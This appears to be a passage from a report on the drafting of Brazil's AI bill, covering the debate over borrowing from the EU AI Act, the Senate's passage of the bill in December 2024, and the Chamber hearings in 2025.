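Speakers were already objecting to following Europe too quickly before the commission had a draft. At the spring hearings Ricardo Campos, who teaches in Frankfurt, said that Brazil did not need to be the first country to regulate AI. Veiga urged caution because most developed countries still had no framework. Sergio Paulo Gallindo, who led the technology industry association Brasscom, argued that advanced countries legislate late to encourage innovation. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil warned against importing regulatory concepts, but he was talking about "responsive regulation", which adjusts enforcement to how companies behave, rather than the EU draft.

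EU governments agreed their common negotiating position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, the same day the Brazilian commission delivered its text. Anyone who copied the 2021 proposal was copying a text its drafters expected to change.

In the statement of reasons, the drafters wrote that their proposal was not and should not be a legal transplant, because Brazil had its own political, economic and social circumstances. They added that several experts at the seminar had also warned against a transplant. They cited the draft's attention to structural racism and vulnerable groups as signs that it had been adapted to Brazil.

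This reply is convincing for the draft as a whole, but not for the high-risk list. Lawmakers constantly borrow from each other, and a list of dangerous uses is sensible to borrow, so it would have been better to acknowledge the borrowing. The charge of copying fails on rights, though. Brazil's draft had its own rights to complain and to an explanation two years before the EU's final law added them. It also had its own version of the fundamental rights assessment that the final law later required from some users of high-risk systems.

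Later critics focused more on the amount of regulation. A commentary published by RedeGN criticized the commission for never explaining why it started from scratch, but called the work technical and well made. The hearings sufficiently explain that decision, since most witnesses had asked for concrete duties that PL 21/2020 lacked. IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, called the Senate's revised text of July 2024 extremely complex and preferred general principles with quick enforcement.

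Most academic work has not measured how far foreign models shaped the draft. Hungria's University of Brasília dissertation examines how closely the bill matches international guidelines and how contact with them strengthens its technical basis. The similarities could come from copying, from common sources, or from drafters reaching similar answers to the same problem.

### What survived in Congress

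Pacheco's bill reproduced the commission's risk chapter with only small changes of wording. Gomes (2024) wrote in *Parecer*, his report for the temporary Senate committee created in August 2023, that the bill had used much of the commission's draft. Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a shorter, 22-article alternative that would have judged each system's risk by the probability and size of its negative effects. The committee devoted a hearing on 1 July 2024 to how the law should classify and assess risk, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024).

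The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the parties. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the text still sorted AI systems by level of risk, with different rules for each level. The bill also kept its high-risk category and its bans on certain uses.

Supervision changed more. Brasil de Fato described a national system in which existing sector regulators would handle most supervision, and the new structure would cover only areas without a sector regulator. This moved the bill away from the commission's central authority and towards what most speakers at the 2022 hearings had wanted. It also brought the bill closer to the American approach and to PL 21/2020.

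A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). By then, risk tiers themselves were no longer very controversial. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), the digital rights coalition that had objected to the commission's membership, wrote of a degree of consensus in favour of them. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, endorsed the same approach in a technical note of about March 2026, when the proposal was still a bill. It is unclear how much further the Chamber had taken it by late 2026.
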